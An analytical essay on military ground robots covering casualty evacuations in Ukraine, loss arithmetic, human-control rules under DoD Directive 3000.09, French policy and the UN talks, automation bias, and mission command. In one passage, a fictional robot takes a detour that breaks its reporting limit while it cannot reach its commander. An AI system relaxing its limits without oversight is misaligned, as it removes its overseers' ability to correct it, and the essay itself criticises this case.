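The share of work done by robots can also fall. Zinkevych, whose company NC13 belongs to the same brigade, said robots had handled up to 80 per cent of logistics in the summer but only about half once the weather worsened and machines ran short, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*. Soldiers therefore have to stay in practice at carrying the loads that robots cannot take.

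### The Bizon evacuation near Pokrovsk

People still do a lot when a robot carries the casualty, as an evacuation in March 2026 shows. A Ukrainian paratrooper of the 25th Airborne Brigade had been at his position for about a month and a half when he was moving roughly 900 metres to another and stepped on a mine, losing his foot. His comrades gave him first aid and took him to a dugout.

His commander, who uses the name Burzhui, said that mines and constant fire ruled out a vehicle, which left going on foot or sending a robot (Levytska, 2026, *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated*). The brigade sent a Bizon, a ground robot with a passenger capsule, on a route of 12 kilometres each way. Soldiers at the position loaded the wounded man into it, and the operator began driving it back in the dark.

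About halfway back, the crew received an order to hide because there were too many Russian drones in the sky. Nets along both sides of the road made it hard to turn off into the forest, so the robot stopped on the road, where a first-person-view drone hit it.

The crew lost contact with the robot. Ten or fifteen minutes later, Burzhui reported that they had probably lost it and needed to send up a drone to look. Five minutes after that, the casualty phoned him and said he had no new wounds.

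Accounts of what happened next differ slightly. According to ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026), the man got out of the capsule and reached a position of the neighbouring 68th Jaeger Brigade on his own. According to Levytska, soldiers from that brigade picked him up. In both accounts, people carried out the rest of the evacuation, and drivers took him to a medical post. The operation took about 12 hours, and doctors amputated his right foot.

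Bidochko's shorter account mentions the drone strike and the lost signal but omits the neighbouring brigade, which makes the robot look more self-sufficient than it was. The robot saved a stretcher team from having to cross the mined ground nearest the front. But the casualty survived the second half of the evacuation because he was conscious, could get out with one foot, and happened to be near friendly soldiers. A heavily sedated man would have stayed in the disabled robot on an open road.

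The nets also show the limits of a predictable route. They presumably protected traffic from drones, but they kept the robot from hiding when it needed to. Before sending a robot along a route like this, a planner could mark places where it can turn off.

### Seven robots for one soldier

The First Separate Medical Battalion, a Ukrainian unit that helps nearby brigades recover their wounded, publicised a more extreme case in November 2025. A soldier with a shattered foot was stuck in a Russian-held settlement. Soldier magazine's *Robot rescue* reports that aerial drones brought him food and water. He had worn a tourniquet for 33 days by the time a seventh robot set out to fetch him.

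The six earlier attempts had each ended with the loss of a robot. Four of the robots belonged to neighbouring units. Bidochko says all six were destroyed, while Euromaidan Press' *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued* describes them as "destroyed or rendered inoperable".

The seventh was a Maul, a wheeled robot with a quad bike base and an armoured capsule. On the way in, it hit an anti-personnel mine and carried on with a damaged wheel. It reached the soldier and turned back with him inside. A Russian drone then dropped a munition on it, but the capsule protected him. According to *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025), the robot covered 64 kilometres, 37 of them on the damaged wheel, in 5 hours 58 minutes. The 64 kilometres are the whole journey, so Rivero is wrong to place the soldier 64 kilometres inside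 Russian-held territory. Soldier magazine's figure of about 30 kilometres is more plausible.

The six lost robots would have cost about $180,000 at $30,000 each, the midpoint of the $24,000 to $36,000 that Haladei gives as the price of a Maul. This assumes they were all priced like Mauls, but the neighbouring units may have used other models.

Suppose the army had instead sent stretcher teams of four, and each member had a 10 per cent chance of being killed or seriously injured on every attempt. These numbers are illustrative. One attempt would result in 0.4 casualties on average and seven in 2.8, so the army would expect nearly three casualties to save one person.

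| | Robots (what happened) | Stretcher teams (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 7 | 7 |
| Machines lost | 6 | 0 |
| Times a rescuer crossed the route | 0 | 28 |
| Expected casualties among rescuers on the route | 0 | 2.8 |

The table overstates the robots' advantage, because no sensible commander would send seven teams on foot across about 30 kilometres of enemy-held ground. The commander would probably send none. The realistic alternative was to leave the man where he was, so the robots saved his life rather than the lives of 28 stretcher-bearers.

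Losing robots can also lead to casualties elsewhere. If, again only as an illustration, each of the six lost robots would otherwise have made 18 supply trips with 250 kilograms, together they would have delivered 27 tons. Soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would need 1,350 walks to deliver the same amount. If they had to make those walks, and one in a thousand ended in death or serious injury, the loss of the robots would lead to 1.35 casualties. Slightly more people would then be killed or seriously injured than the rescue saved.

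With enough spare robots, nobody has to make those supply walks, and the unit uses mostly money and operators' time instead. So before sending a seventh robot, a commander should ask how many remain for supply, which matters much more than the price of each one.

### The estimate of 30 per cent fewer losses

The most quoted estimate of the overall benefit is that ground robots reduce losses by up to 30 per cent. Bidochko correctly presents it as the result of a 2024 Ukrainian General Staff model. The figure comes from a simulation by the Central Research Institute of Ukraine's armed forces, which an unnamed General Staff source described to the Ukrainian news site NV. The source said experience at the front had confirmed the result, but Defence ReDefined and Charter 97's *The Ukrainian forces are using robotized military equipment at the front* (2024) both relayed the story without casualty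 figures to support this.

Some sources have exaggerated the claim when repeating it. In its headline, Charter 97 turned a cut of almost a third into a fall of "almost threefold", or about two thirds. Rivero writes that robots *have* reduced casualties by up to 30 per cent, according to the General Staff. A cut that large across the whole army would be surprising in 2024, when, by Rivero's own figures, Ukrainian industry delivered only 2,000 ground robots, compared with 15,000 the following year.

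Neither report of the simulation gives its assumptions, but simple arithmetic shows what a result of this size requires. The reduction in a unit's losses is roughly

*share of losses that happen on the tasks in question × share of those trips that robots take over × share of the danger that a robot removes from each trip.*

Suppose half of a unit's losses happen during supply and evacuation, robots take over three quarters of the trips, and each robot trip removes 80 per cent of the danger. With these invented figures, robots would cut the unit's total losses by 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 30 per cent. If bad weather reduces the robots' share of trips to half, the cut falls to 20 per cent. The 30 per cent estimate is believable for a unit with plenty of robots and regular supply routes, but a planner should treat it as close to the best case. It may not hold for an army in a different kind of war.

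(The Third Army Corps' plan to replace about 30 per cent of its infantry with robots by the end of 2026, which Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it* describes, is unrelated to this estimate.)

### Whether safer missions lead to more missions

This arithmetic assumes that commanders would order the same missions with or without robots, but they may order more if they have robots. If a robot removes four fifths of the danger from each trip and the commander then orders five times as many trips, people face as much danger as before.

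Robots make commanders more persistent. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes a brigade that tried eight times to recover a wounded man from behind enemy positions, then brought in the First Medical Battalion. The battalion got him out on the eleventh try, after two robots had been lost.

*Two wounded Ukrainian soldiers rescued from right under Russians' noses* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) reports from the same battalion's control room as it faced this choice. A Maul had just brought back one of two wounded soldiers after a three-hour run. The other had been wearing a tourniquet since 08:30, but more Russian drones were now in the air. The battalion's commander, Asan Charukhov, replaced the tired operator and sent the robot out again. Just as soldiers at the position closed the capsule lid over the second man, a drone exploded above them. The soldiers, lightly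 injured, dived into a ditch, and the robot drove off.

While it was on its way back, members of the battalion argued about whether they should have made the second run. Charukhov answered that they would not get another chance, because by the next day the road could be mined or there could be nobody left to save. Both wounded men survived.

Charukhov answers part of the objection well. Waiting was dangerous too, and extra missions are welcome when they save people whom an army would otherwise have abandoned. The success does not prove that the risk was right, since the drone could easily have killed the loading party. But he was weighing one danger to people against another, rather than sending a robot simply because it was available.

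Doctrine can make that weighing a habit. Before the first run, the commander should count everyone the mission exposes, including the passenger, the soldiers who load the robot and anyone who might have to fetch it. The commander should also set how many robots the unit can lose and name who may approve another attempt after that. This rule would still have allowed the seventh robot, if somebody had checked what was left for supply.

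The objection is harder to answer for resupply. A unit that can supply an isolated position by robot may keep soldiers there much longer than it would if people had to carry the supplies under fire. The man rescued from Vovchansk had spent 275 days at his position. It is not clear that robots prolonged his stay, and his commanders may have had nobody to replace him. But an army that counts only casualties per supply trip would miss the danger of longer stays. It should compare monthly losses across the whole unit, including the soldiers at the isolated position.

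## Choosing which decisions stay with people

An army that assigns a robot to guard duty still has to settle who decides when it shoots. Even one burst of fire depends on several decisions, and the army can leave some to software and keep others for people. Doctrine that requires only "a human in the loop" does not specify which decisions the human makes.

### Five decisions in one engagement

Suppose an armed robot is watching a road junction at night, as the Ukrainian company NC13's robot did, and a drone spots a figure moving towards it along a ditch. The table divides the engagement into five decisions, with rough time estimates for a remotely fired machine gun.

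| Decision | Who usually makes it | Information needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot goes | Platoon leader, with the operator choosing the path | Map, positions of friendly troops, reports of civilians | Minutes to hours |
| What it has detected | Software, the drone crew and the operator | Clear images, preferably from two angles | Seconds to minutes |
| Whether the target is lawful | Operator or commander | Who the person is, what they are doing, who is nearby | Seconds in an attack, otherwise longer |
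| Whether to fire | Operator, within limits the commander has set | The above, plus the plan and the ammunition left | Seconds |
| When to stop | Operator | A live view of the target | A second or two |

The choice of position affects all the other decisions, though it looks harmless. A platoon leader who puts the robot at a junction that villagers use to fetch water has made a wrongful shot more likely before anybody appears on the screen. The leader also has the most time for this decision, and can ask the neighbouring unit whether it has a patrol out.

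Software can do much of the detecting, but its mistakes carry over into later decisions because an operator who sees only a box marked "armed person" starts from the software's conclusion. The operator has to see the image itself to notice that the software has mistaken a shovel for a rifle.

The law of war is strictest about the third decision. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one, and they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. France, Australia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the treaty's rules as customary law.

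A lawful target is not always worth shooting. The platoon leader may want to let the figure in the ditch go so that the drone can follow him back to his unit, or to save the robot's 300 rounds for a larger group. A program that fires at every lawful target therefore takes a tactical decision away from the commander.

The decision to stop firing leaves the operator the least time. The law protects soldiers from the moment they surrender, or once wounds have put them out of the fight. A heavy machine gun fires about eight rounds a second. If the video arrives half a second late and the operator takes another second to react, the gun fires about a dozen more rounds after a soldier raises his hands. Doctrine can reduce this number by requiring short bursts with a pause to look after each one.

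### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known national rule on these decisions is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The directive does not forbid robots to use lethal force, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. People often state that it does one or the other; Vergun (2015), for example, stated that it forbids robots to use lethal force. When the directive was reissued, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," as Breaking Defense reported.

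The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) centrally requires designers to build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that human judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. On that reading, a commander could satisfy the rule mainly through the first decision in the table.

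The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but its software may still find, track and rank possible targets and choose when to fire.

A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. If an operator marks three vehicles at the edge of a wood and lets the software time the attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sets it to attack any tank of a certain model that comes out of the wood, it is autonomous, because the software selects the individual targets.

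Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or ask the operator again. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive therefore allows a robot that picks out people and shoots them if it passes the review, or if the deputy secretary waives the review and the robot meets the other requirements.

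Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, including supervised ones that defend uncrewed vehicles against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. For example, a supply robot could carry a gun that automatically shot down attacking drones while an operator watched, though the gun would still need testing and a legal review. The army would need senior review to let the same gun fire automatically at approaching soldiers. The claim that American robots may engage only objects seems to come from misreading this exemption as a ban on everything it doesn't cover.

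The directive does not cover mines, which explode without anyone deciding at that moment, so a commander who lays them by robot has to consult other rules. It requires reviewers to verify, before a system is fielded, that its doctrine, training and controls have been shown to let people exercise judgment. Reviewers would have little to verify in a manual whose only guidance was "the operator remains responsible."

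Written rules also do not guarantee that people will follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that, according to officials, Pentagon projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects the watchdog surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

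The wording is also less settled now. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. In a letter that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would keep autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans.

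Analysts disagree about how far the Pentagon should change its definitions of autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a limited update. CSIS, a Washington think tank, would treat the whole chain from sensor to shot as one weapon system. The CSIS proposal matters for small units because they can divide an engagement among several machines. A drone may detect a person, a laptop program may label him hostile, and a robot may fire. Each machine's role looks limited when an official reviews it separately, but together the machines may leave the operator almost nothing to decide.

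### The French position

French policy sounds stricter. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said that France would refuse to entrust decisions over life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control.

In 2021 the ministry's defence ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from lethal weapons that include some autonomy. France renounces only fully autonomous ones, which could define or change the framework of their own mission without a human's approval. It may develop weapons of the second kind. After assessing the situation, a commander may entrust such a weapon with identifying, classifying and engaging targets within set limits, but remains responsible for the result.

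France might permit a robot that fires at vehicles in an area an officer has marked out, though the American definition would count it as autonomous. So "France rejects killer robots" and "America allows them" could describe policies on the same machine. The French rule clearly forbids the junction robot's software to move its own boundary or invent a new mission, but it is less clear about who must look at the man in the ditch. De Boisboissel's proposal, in which a soldier identifies the target and authorises the shot, is stricter than the French policy.

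### What the UN talks settled

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Many governments once spoke of "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the treaty's expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

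The new phrase joins "judgement", the American term, to "control", which many campaigners and other governments prefer. Delegates were still arguing about its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from that December, placed it next to a rule that armies may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of war. ThePrint explained the phrase as a way to ensure that weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves comply with that law.

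Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) welcomed the draft's emphasis on the role of humans. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries then agreed a text. A United Nations transcript records the group's chair telling a later meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

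States agreed on the words but still disagreed about what they require. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey stated for the record that the words should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also held that the references to judgement and control created no new legal standard.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks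 Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) called the same result an agreement. Both headlines are fair, since the experts do have a new drafting task, but an army writing a manual in 2027 will have no new treaty to follow.

Existing law still applies. The UN phrase leaves the context open, and doctrine could specify it. Doctrine might let a robot fire on moving vehicles in a stretch of desert that a drone has watched all day, but require an operator to approve each target in a village.

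### Four elements of meaningful human control

The older phrase, "meaningful human control", remains useful because its supporters tried to define it. Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought it into the debate in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out four elements of it for the group in 2016, and most definitions include similar ones.

The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. An operator at the junction should know, for instance, that the camera confuses people with animals in fog. The user also needs accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and where it will act. A person must be able to judge and act in time, and to intervene if things change, and somebody has to be accountable for the outcome.

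A unit can satisfy the last element while failing the others. Armies are good at naming a responsible officer, but an officer who must decide in ten seconds from a blurred picture has little control. Blaming that officer afterwards does little to prevent another mistake.

### How a human decision becomes nominal

Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrate this among trained soldiers. On 23 March an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars.

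According to the British defence ministry's 2004 summary of its investigation, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of who was flying where. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

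A person approved that launch, but the human role was even smaller on 2 April, when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

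In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust it. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition made about 41,000 flights and faced nine enemy missile attacks. If the computers had recognised all nine attacks and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, four of their thirteen missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. Operators who knew only that the computer identified aircraft correctly 99.99 per cent of the time would have trusted its missile warnings far too much.

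Psychologists call this readiness automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it in 2024 with a simulated drone task. Participants saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, most people reversed their decision, including decisions to kill. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The participants were students and online volunteers in a task designed to be uncertain, so the exact figures would not carry over to trained soldiers.

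Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, also published in 2024. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The researchers gave some participants advice they said came from a human analyst, and gave others advice they said came from an AI system. They also varied how well tested they said the adviser was. Participants could then change their answer.

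People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's responses also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser sounded.

This should worry an army that plans to give its operators a short course, because a few days with a robot that works well may move soldiers from suspicion to overconfidence. The participants were members of the public and were not under fire, so the experiment cannot show how long a course needs to be. It is still a reason to include exercises in which the software presents a wrong answer with high confidence and the operator has to catch the error.

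Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

A unit can look for signs that approval has become a formality. Operators may approve nearly everything in the same two or three seconds, whatever is on the screen. Their only information may come from the software that made the recommendation. Refusing may require a written explanation, while approving takes one click. In the worst design, the weapon fires unless the operator objects, so an operator who is looking at another screen has in effect approved the shot.

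### One operator and four robots

Time pressure can make approval nominal even for an alert and sceptical operator. Imagine one who supervises four armed robots. All the figures here are illustrative. On a quiet night each robot sends 15 alerts an hour, and the operator spends a third of the time on driving, batteries and the radio. The time left for each alert is

*3,600 seconds × share of time free for alerts ÷ (number of robots × alerts per robot per hour).*

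This comes to 2,400 ÷ 60, or 40 seconds. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the operator can just about keep up. The check involves looking at the image, asking the drone crew for another angle, and making sure that no friendly patrol is nearby.

During an attack, each robot sends 60 alerts an hour.

| | Quiet night | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour from four robots | 60 | 240 |
| Seconds available per alert | 40 | 10 |
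| Checking needed per hour | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Time free for checking | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

The operator can now check only 80 of the 240 alerts properly. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time and the operator approves everything, 12 of that hour's approvals will be wrong. The operator's record will still look excellent, with 228 of 240 approvals correct.

The quiet night is also harder than the average suggests, because alerts tend to bunch. If they arrive at random, once a minute on average, the next one has a 39 per cent chance of arriving within the 30 seconds the operator needs for the current one.

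To restore 30 seconds per alert during the attack, the operator would have to supervise one robot instead of four, or the software would have to send a third as many alerts. Sending fewer alerts would hide some detections from the operator, perhaps including a real attacker. A commander could also forbid the robots to fire on any alert that nobody has checked. This rule would protect civilians and friendly soldiers but let some attackers through, and the commander should decide whether to adopt it before the attack. The number of robots one operator can run therefore depends partly on the law, as well as on the operator's skill.

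### Approving an attack in advance

Constant approval is slow and needs a signal that the enemy can cut, and these are more basic weaknesses than the operator's workload. A first-person-view drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres in about seven seconds. If a robot detects an attacking drone at that distance, an operator who needs ten seconds to approve a shot will lose the robot. If the robot can fire only with permission, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. Longer transmissions may also help the enemy find the operator.

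Hepworth and colleagues object more broadly that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which machines act within a commander's intent. Their criticism fits the operator with four robots, whose ten-second approvals add delay but little judgement. It is less convincing against the 2016 definition, since timely judgement need not mean approving each shot.

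People can instead give their approval earlier, for a limited place, time and class of target. A company commander might authorise a robot to fire, without any further signal, on armoured vehicles on one kilometre of road between 02:00 and 04:00. Before doing so, the commander could check that drones had seen no civilians there since dusk, warn the neighbouring units, and ask when the next ambulance was due. The commander could spend twenty minutes on this decision, far longer than any operator can spend on an alert during an attack.

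An armed robot should stop by itself when its time limit runs out or when it leaves its assigned area. If it has lost its signal, it cannot be told that the plan has changed, so these limits must be safe without later correction.

In an American unit, a robot given this order would count as autonomous under the 2023 directive, because "armoured vehicles on this road" is a class of target, not a specific group that an operator has selected. The robot would normally need senior approval long before it reached the company. A captain could not authorise this use by writing it into an order, and the directive forbids commanders to modify weapons for such uses without approval.

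Approval in advance also means that nobody looks at the individual target before the shot, and no check at 01:40 can replace that look. The situation can change after the commander has judged it. An ambulance may take the road because another is blocked, or a captured vehicle may come back with a friendly crew.

Shorter windows reduce this risk. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for a target uses the road once every six hours on average. The chance that at least one appears is about 28 per cent in a two-hour window and about 4 per cent in a 15-minute window. The commander could renew the approval every 15 minutes after checking the road again by drone, although this brings back some dependence on a signal.

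The class of target matters even more. Incoming drones have nobody aboard and rarely resemble anything civilian, so little is lost by letting a robot defend itself against them without a human decision, provided that friendly drones stay clear and stray rounds will land somewhere safe. Armoured vehicles are easier to distinguish from civilian vehicles than cars are. People are the most difficult class, because their protection depends on what they do. A soldier with a rifle is a lawful target until he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and either can happen within seconds of the robot detecting him.

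Doctrine could therefore permit advance approval for firing on drones fairly freely, allow it for armoured vehicles where somebody has recently checked the area, and require an operator to look at each person before the robot fires at them. Under this last rule, the robot at the junction will let infantry walk past when the enemy jams the signal, and the platoon leader will need soldiers or another weapon to stop them.

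## Giving orders to a machine and the limits of its obedience

A rule that lets a robot fire on vehicles but makes it wait for an operator before firing on people is a kind of order. Someone has to word it so that the machine does what the commander meant. Armies have long experience of wording orders for people, but those orders work partly because a sensible subordinate fills in what the commander left out. A robot may not fill in those gaps, or may fill them in ways the commander never wanted.

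### Partner, working dog or teammate

Military writers often explain a soldier's relationship with a robot by comparing the robot to something familiar. De Boisboissel calls it a tool for the commander and a partner for the troops, docile and reliable as long as the technology works. Soldiers can count on it because it is predictable, much as they count on a rifle. The robot therefore has very little initiative, except in sudden danger, when de Boisboissel says it has to keep out of the soldiers' way without precise instructions. The commander takes full responsibility for a decision to fire.

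In a Defense News interview that Army Times carried in 2023, Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman, then Rainey's deputy at Army Futures Command, said that a robot is sometimes there to put a soldier in a good position to do what only a human can do. At other times, he said, robots may be "like working dogs", and the soldier's job is to get the robot into position. A dog that sniffs out explosives has some initiative, since it follows the scent wherever it leads, but the handler chooses the area, interprets the dog's behaviour and answers for the result.

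*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) builds its approach on this comparison. Wood wants people who work with opaque military AI to see themselves as its handlers rather than its users, partly because this makes clear who is responsible for what the system does. Wood also borrows a distinction from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust, the belief that someone is capable and reliable, and moral trust, the belief that they are sincere and ethical. A targeting system that hits enemy vehicles every time but never checks for civilians nearby deserves performance trust but no moral trust.

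A robot differs from a dog in ways that matter for doctrine. A handler may work with the same dog for years, but a software update can change a robot's behaviour overnight, so its operator may no longer know its habits. Fifty robots with the same software may also all mistake the same shadow for a man, whereas dogs make different mistakes from one another.

Calling a robot a "teammate" implies more than either of these comparisons. The word appears in the title of an Australian Army paper, *From Tools to Teammates*, and Hepworth and colleagues also treat robots as active members of a team. A human teammate acts without waiting for instructions, trusts the others and shares the blame. A robot can sometimes act without instructions, but it cannot trust or take blame. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, the philosopher Rob Sparrow points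 out that computers will not feel regret or stand trial for war crimes, and will not be able to explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag.

Soldiers may start to treat a robot as a teammate without being told to. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to a familiar beacon. The soldiers conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant and treat it like the platoon's dog. Their mistake is harmless unless the sergeant goes somewhere the vehicle should not follow.

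The working dog is probably the safest comparison for a manual to use, because soldiers already know that a handler is responsible for a dog and that even a well-trained dog can surprise its handler. Wood, however, hopes that people will eventually see these systems as collaborators.

### Bunker's seven principles

Western armies mostly teach mission command, which lets subordinates decide how to carry out their orders. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) asked how far machines can take part in it, starting from the premise that it is "solely meant for human-to-human" command. According to a summary by the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA), which published the paper, Bunker also wrote that no military theorist had imagined armed robots.

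Bunker then judged whether each of the U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command could apply to a machine. Hepworth and colleagues tabulated these judgments in April 2026 and revised four of them.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | Unchanged |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Changed to yes, in the sense of "functional confidence" |
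| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Changed to yes |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Changed to yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Changed to yes, within set bounds |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Unchanged |

According to Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper for the journal *Strategos*, Bunker argues that machines cannot take part in mutual trust because it is partly an emotion and grows out of shared experience. This gap is serious because Hepworth and colleagues found mutual trust in the doctrine of NATO and of four of the five armies they compared. A commander can still have confidence in a robot, but only in conditions like those where it has already worked well.

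Subordinates' trust in a commander affects what they are willing to say, as well as whether they will carry out a dangerous order. A lieutenant who trusts the captain will admit to being lost, or to having misread the map an hour ago. A robot will carry out the dangerous order without trusting the commander, but it reports only the faults that its designers thought to look for.

Bunker concludes that robots can achieve shared understanding in matters of logic but not of morality. A robot can store the outline of a school and the rule that it must not fire there. It does not grasp what the school means to the people of the village, so it may not expect parents to run towards the building when shelling starts. Hepworth and colleagues change Bunker's mixed verdict to a yes because a robot can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent. But they also write that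 researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has defined the machine's side. On that evidence, Bunker's verdict still seems better.

Whether a robot can follow a commander's intent and orders depends on how well the commander can define the problem. A mission order states the result the subordinate must achieve, so a robot that plans its own route to a map reference by 03:00 is already following a very simple one. It can also work towards an end state that it can check, such as a casualty reaching a surgeon. A lieutenant can work towards "Leave the villagers on our side", but a robot has no reliable way to tell whether it has achieved this.

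Bunker thought that machine decisions became much worse than human ones as a situation grew more complex, and pointed out that computers had beaten people only in tightly defined settings such as chess, go and poker. This argument is weaker now because AI can handle problems that are far less tightly defined. A robot of 2026 can therefore probably follow a wider range of orders than Bunker expected, but it will not necessarily understand a purpose that its commander has not spelled out.

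### Initiative and a 7 per cent detour

Disciplined initiative means acting without new orders to achieve what the commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional robot that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The robot proposes three routes, and the commander picks one and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

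Dust on the track makes the robot slow down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. Going round it would add 7 per cent, and the robot's message to the commander does not get through. The robot takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it once the message arrives.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and in the story it is. But the robot relaxed one of its limits when nobody could correct it. If the detour had crossed a neighbouring unit's minefield, the same behaviour could have killed the passenger. The commander also never told the robot what to do if it could not report, though this was an obvious possibility.

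An order to a robot should separate preferences from limits. The robot may trade preferences against one another. Travel time is usually a preference, so the robot may accept a longer journey in return for better cover. It must keep to the limits, which always include the boundary with the next unit, even if doing so causes the mission to fail.

The story is also weak evidence for changing the verdicts, because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the robot's success into it. They base their revision partly on that success and partly on recent advances in AI.

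### Competence and risk

Bunker says plainly that a machine can be competent, because it can perform a task successfully without feeling anything about it. This competence applies only to a particular task in particular conditions. A robot that drives well on a dry track, for example, may be useless in mud.

Bunker also assessed machines against seven qualities of commanders and soldiers. According to Viher, the machines showed only competence and communication, and lacked character, courage, commitment, compassion and confidence. The targeting system in Wood's example, which hits every vehicle and never checks for civilians, is competent but lacks the other qualities.

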